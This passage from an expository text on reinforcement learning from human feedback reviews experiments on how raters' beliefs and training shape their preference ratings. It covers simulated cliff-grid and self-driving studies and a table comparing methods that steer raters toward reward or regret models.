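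Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs with simulated raters on a small grid with two cliff squares. They varied how often the system moved at random and how often the raters believed it did. When the system never moved at random, its average return after training was 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, the average return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected no random moves, because the system learned to walk close to the cliffs. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the other level, 10% random moves, raters who expected none did better.

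The researchers then tested whether beliefs change the ratings of real people. They recruited 259 participants to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each pair, the car drove legally in both videos but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

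People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious than the less cautious, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

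The result needs repeating, because the analysis used only ratings that participants gave with extreme confidence, and nearly half the people recruited had dropped out of the analysis by then. Another possible explanation for the result is that watching a crash made people care more about safety in general, which would be a change in their values, not in their beliefs about this car. Participants' written comments support the researchers' account, since those who had seen the crash described the car's skills less favourably, but both their values and their beliefs could have changed.

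Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of what the system currently does. They warn that a developer could use the same technique to manipulate ratings by hiding failures, so they advise choosing a representative sample.

### Training raters to fit the model

The remedies so far change the formula to suit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try the reverse and change how people rate to suit the formula. Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle collects points on its way to a goal, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to steer some of them towards comparing total reward and others towards comparing regret, in three ways:

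- They displayed each path's total reward or regret next to it. Each group had about 40 people.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. Each group had ten people.
- They changed only the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Each group had nine people.

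The researchers also tested whether the teaching carried over to a different game. The table compares each group with one that they did not steer. The last column is about how often a program that learned from the ratings played nearly perfectly.

| Method | Target | Did ratings fit the target better? | Did the program play better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
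| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching | Total reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Teaching | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Total reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. The other two methods could work in practice, but the groups were very small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's ratings in the new game were also already close to the regret model. Regret fitted those ratings better than total reward fitted the ratings of people taught to use total reward, which is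 further evidence for Knox and colleagues' account.

The fourth column shows that ratings can fit the assumed model better but make the reward function harder to identify. This happened when people learned to compare totals and rated paths that way. Chan and colleagues similarly found that simulated drivers' values were sometimes harder to infer when the drivers planned better. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where each path was likely to lead. The clearest effect, though, was to move ratings towards regret, which wasn't the target.

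Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave people's reward functions alone and change only how people turn them into preferences. Their experiments can't establish this for values people already hold, because the participants got their reward function from the rules of a game. The researchers knew how many points each path was worth and could check the program's play against those points. Nobody has a comparable scoring system for answers about cancer. If training the raters changed what they cared about, or taught them to ignore some of it, their ratings would fit the preference model better and the developer would see only that improvement.

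The claim also assumes that people have a reward function before anyone asks them a question. If many raters form their opinions on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, the wording of the question helps create the preference it is supposed to measure. A rater asked which of two answers has better immediate outcomes might choose the one that comforts a patient and give less thought to whether it misleads her.

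Teaching people to judge differently can be legitimate. Gigerenzer's lesson also changed doctors' judgments to fit a formula, but few people would say that it distorted their values. The doctors wanted to know their patients' real chance of having cancer, and the lesson helped them work it out. A rater who learns to add up points in a clip may gain nothing comparable, since the main benefit goes to the developer, who can then use a simpler algorithm. A developer could check whether the training served the raters' own aims by showing them the answers that the resulting reward model ranks highest and asking whether they agree. But raters trained to use the formula might judge those answers by it too.
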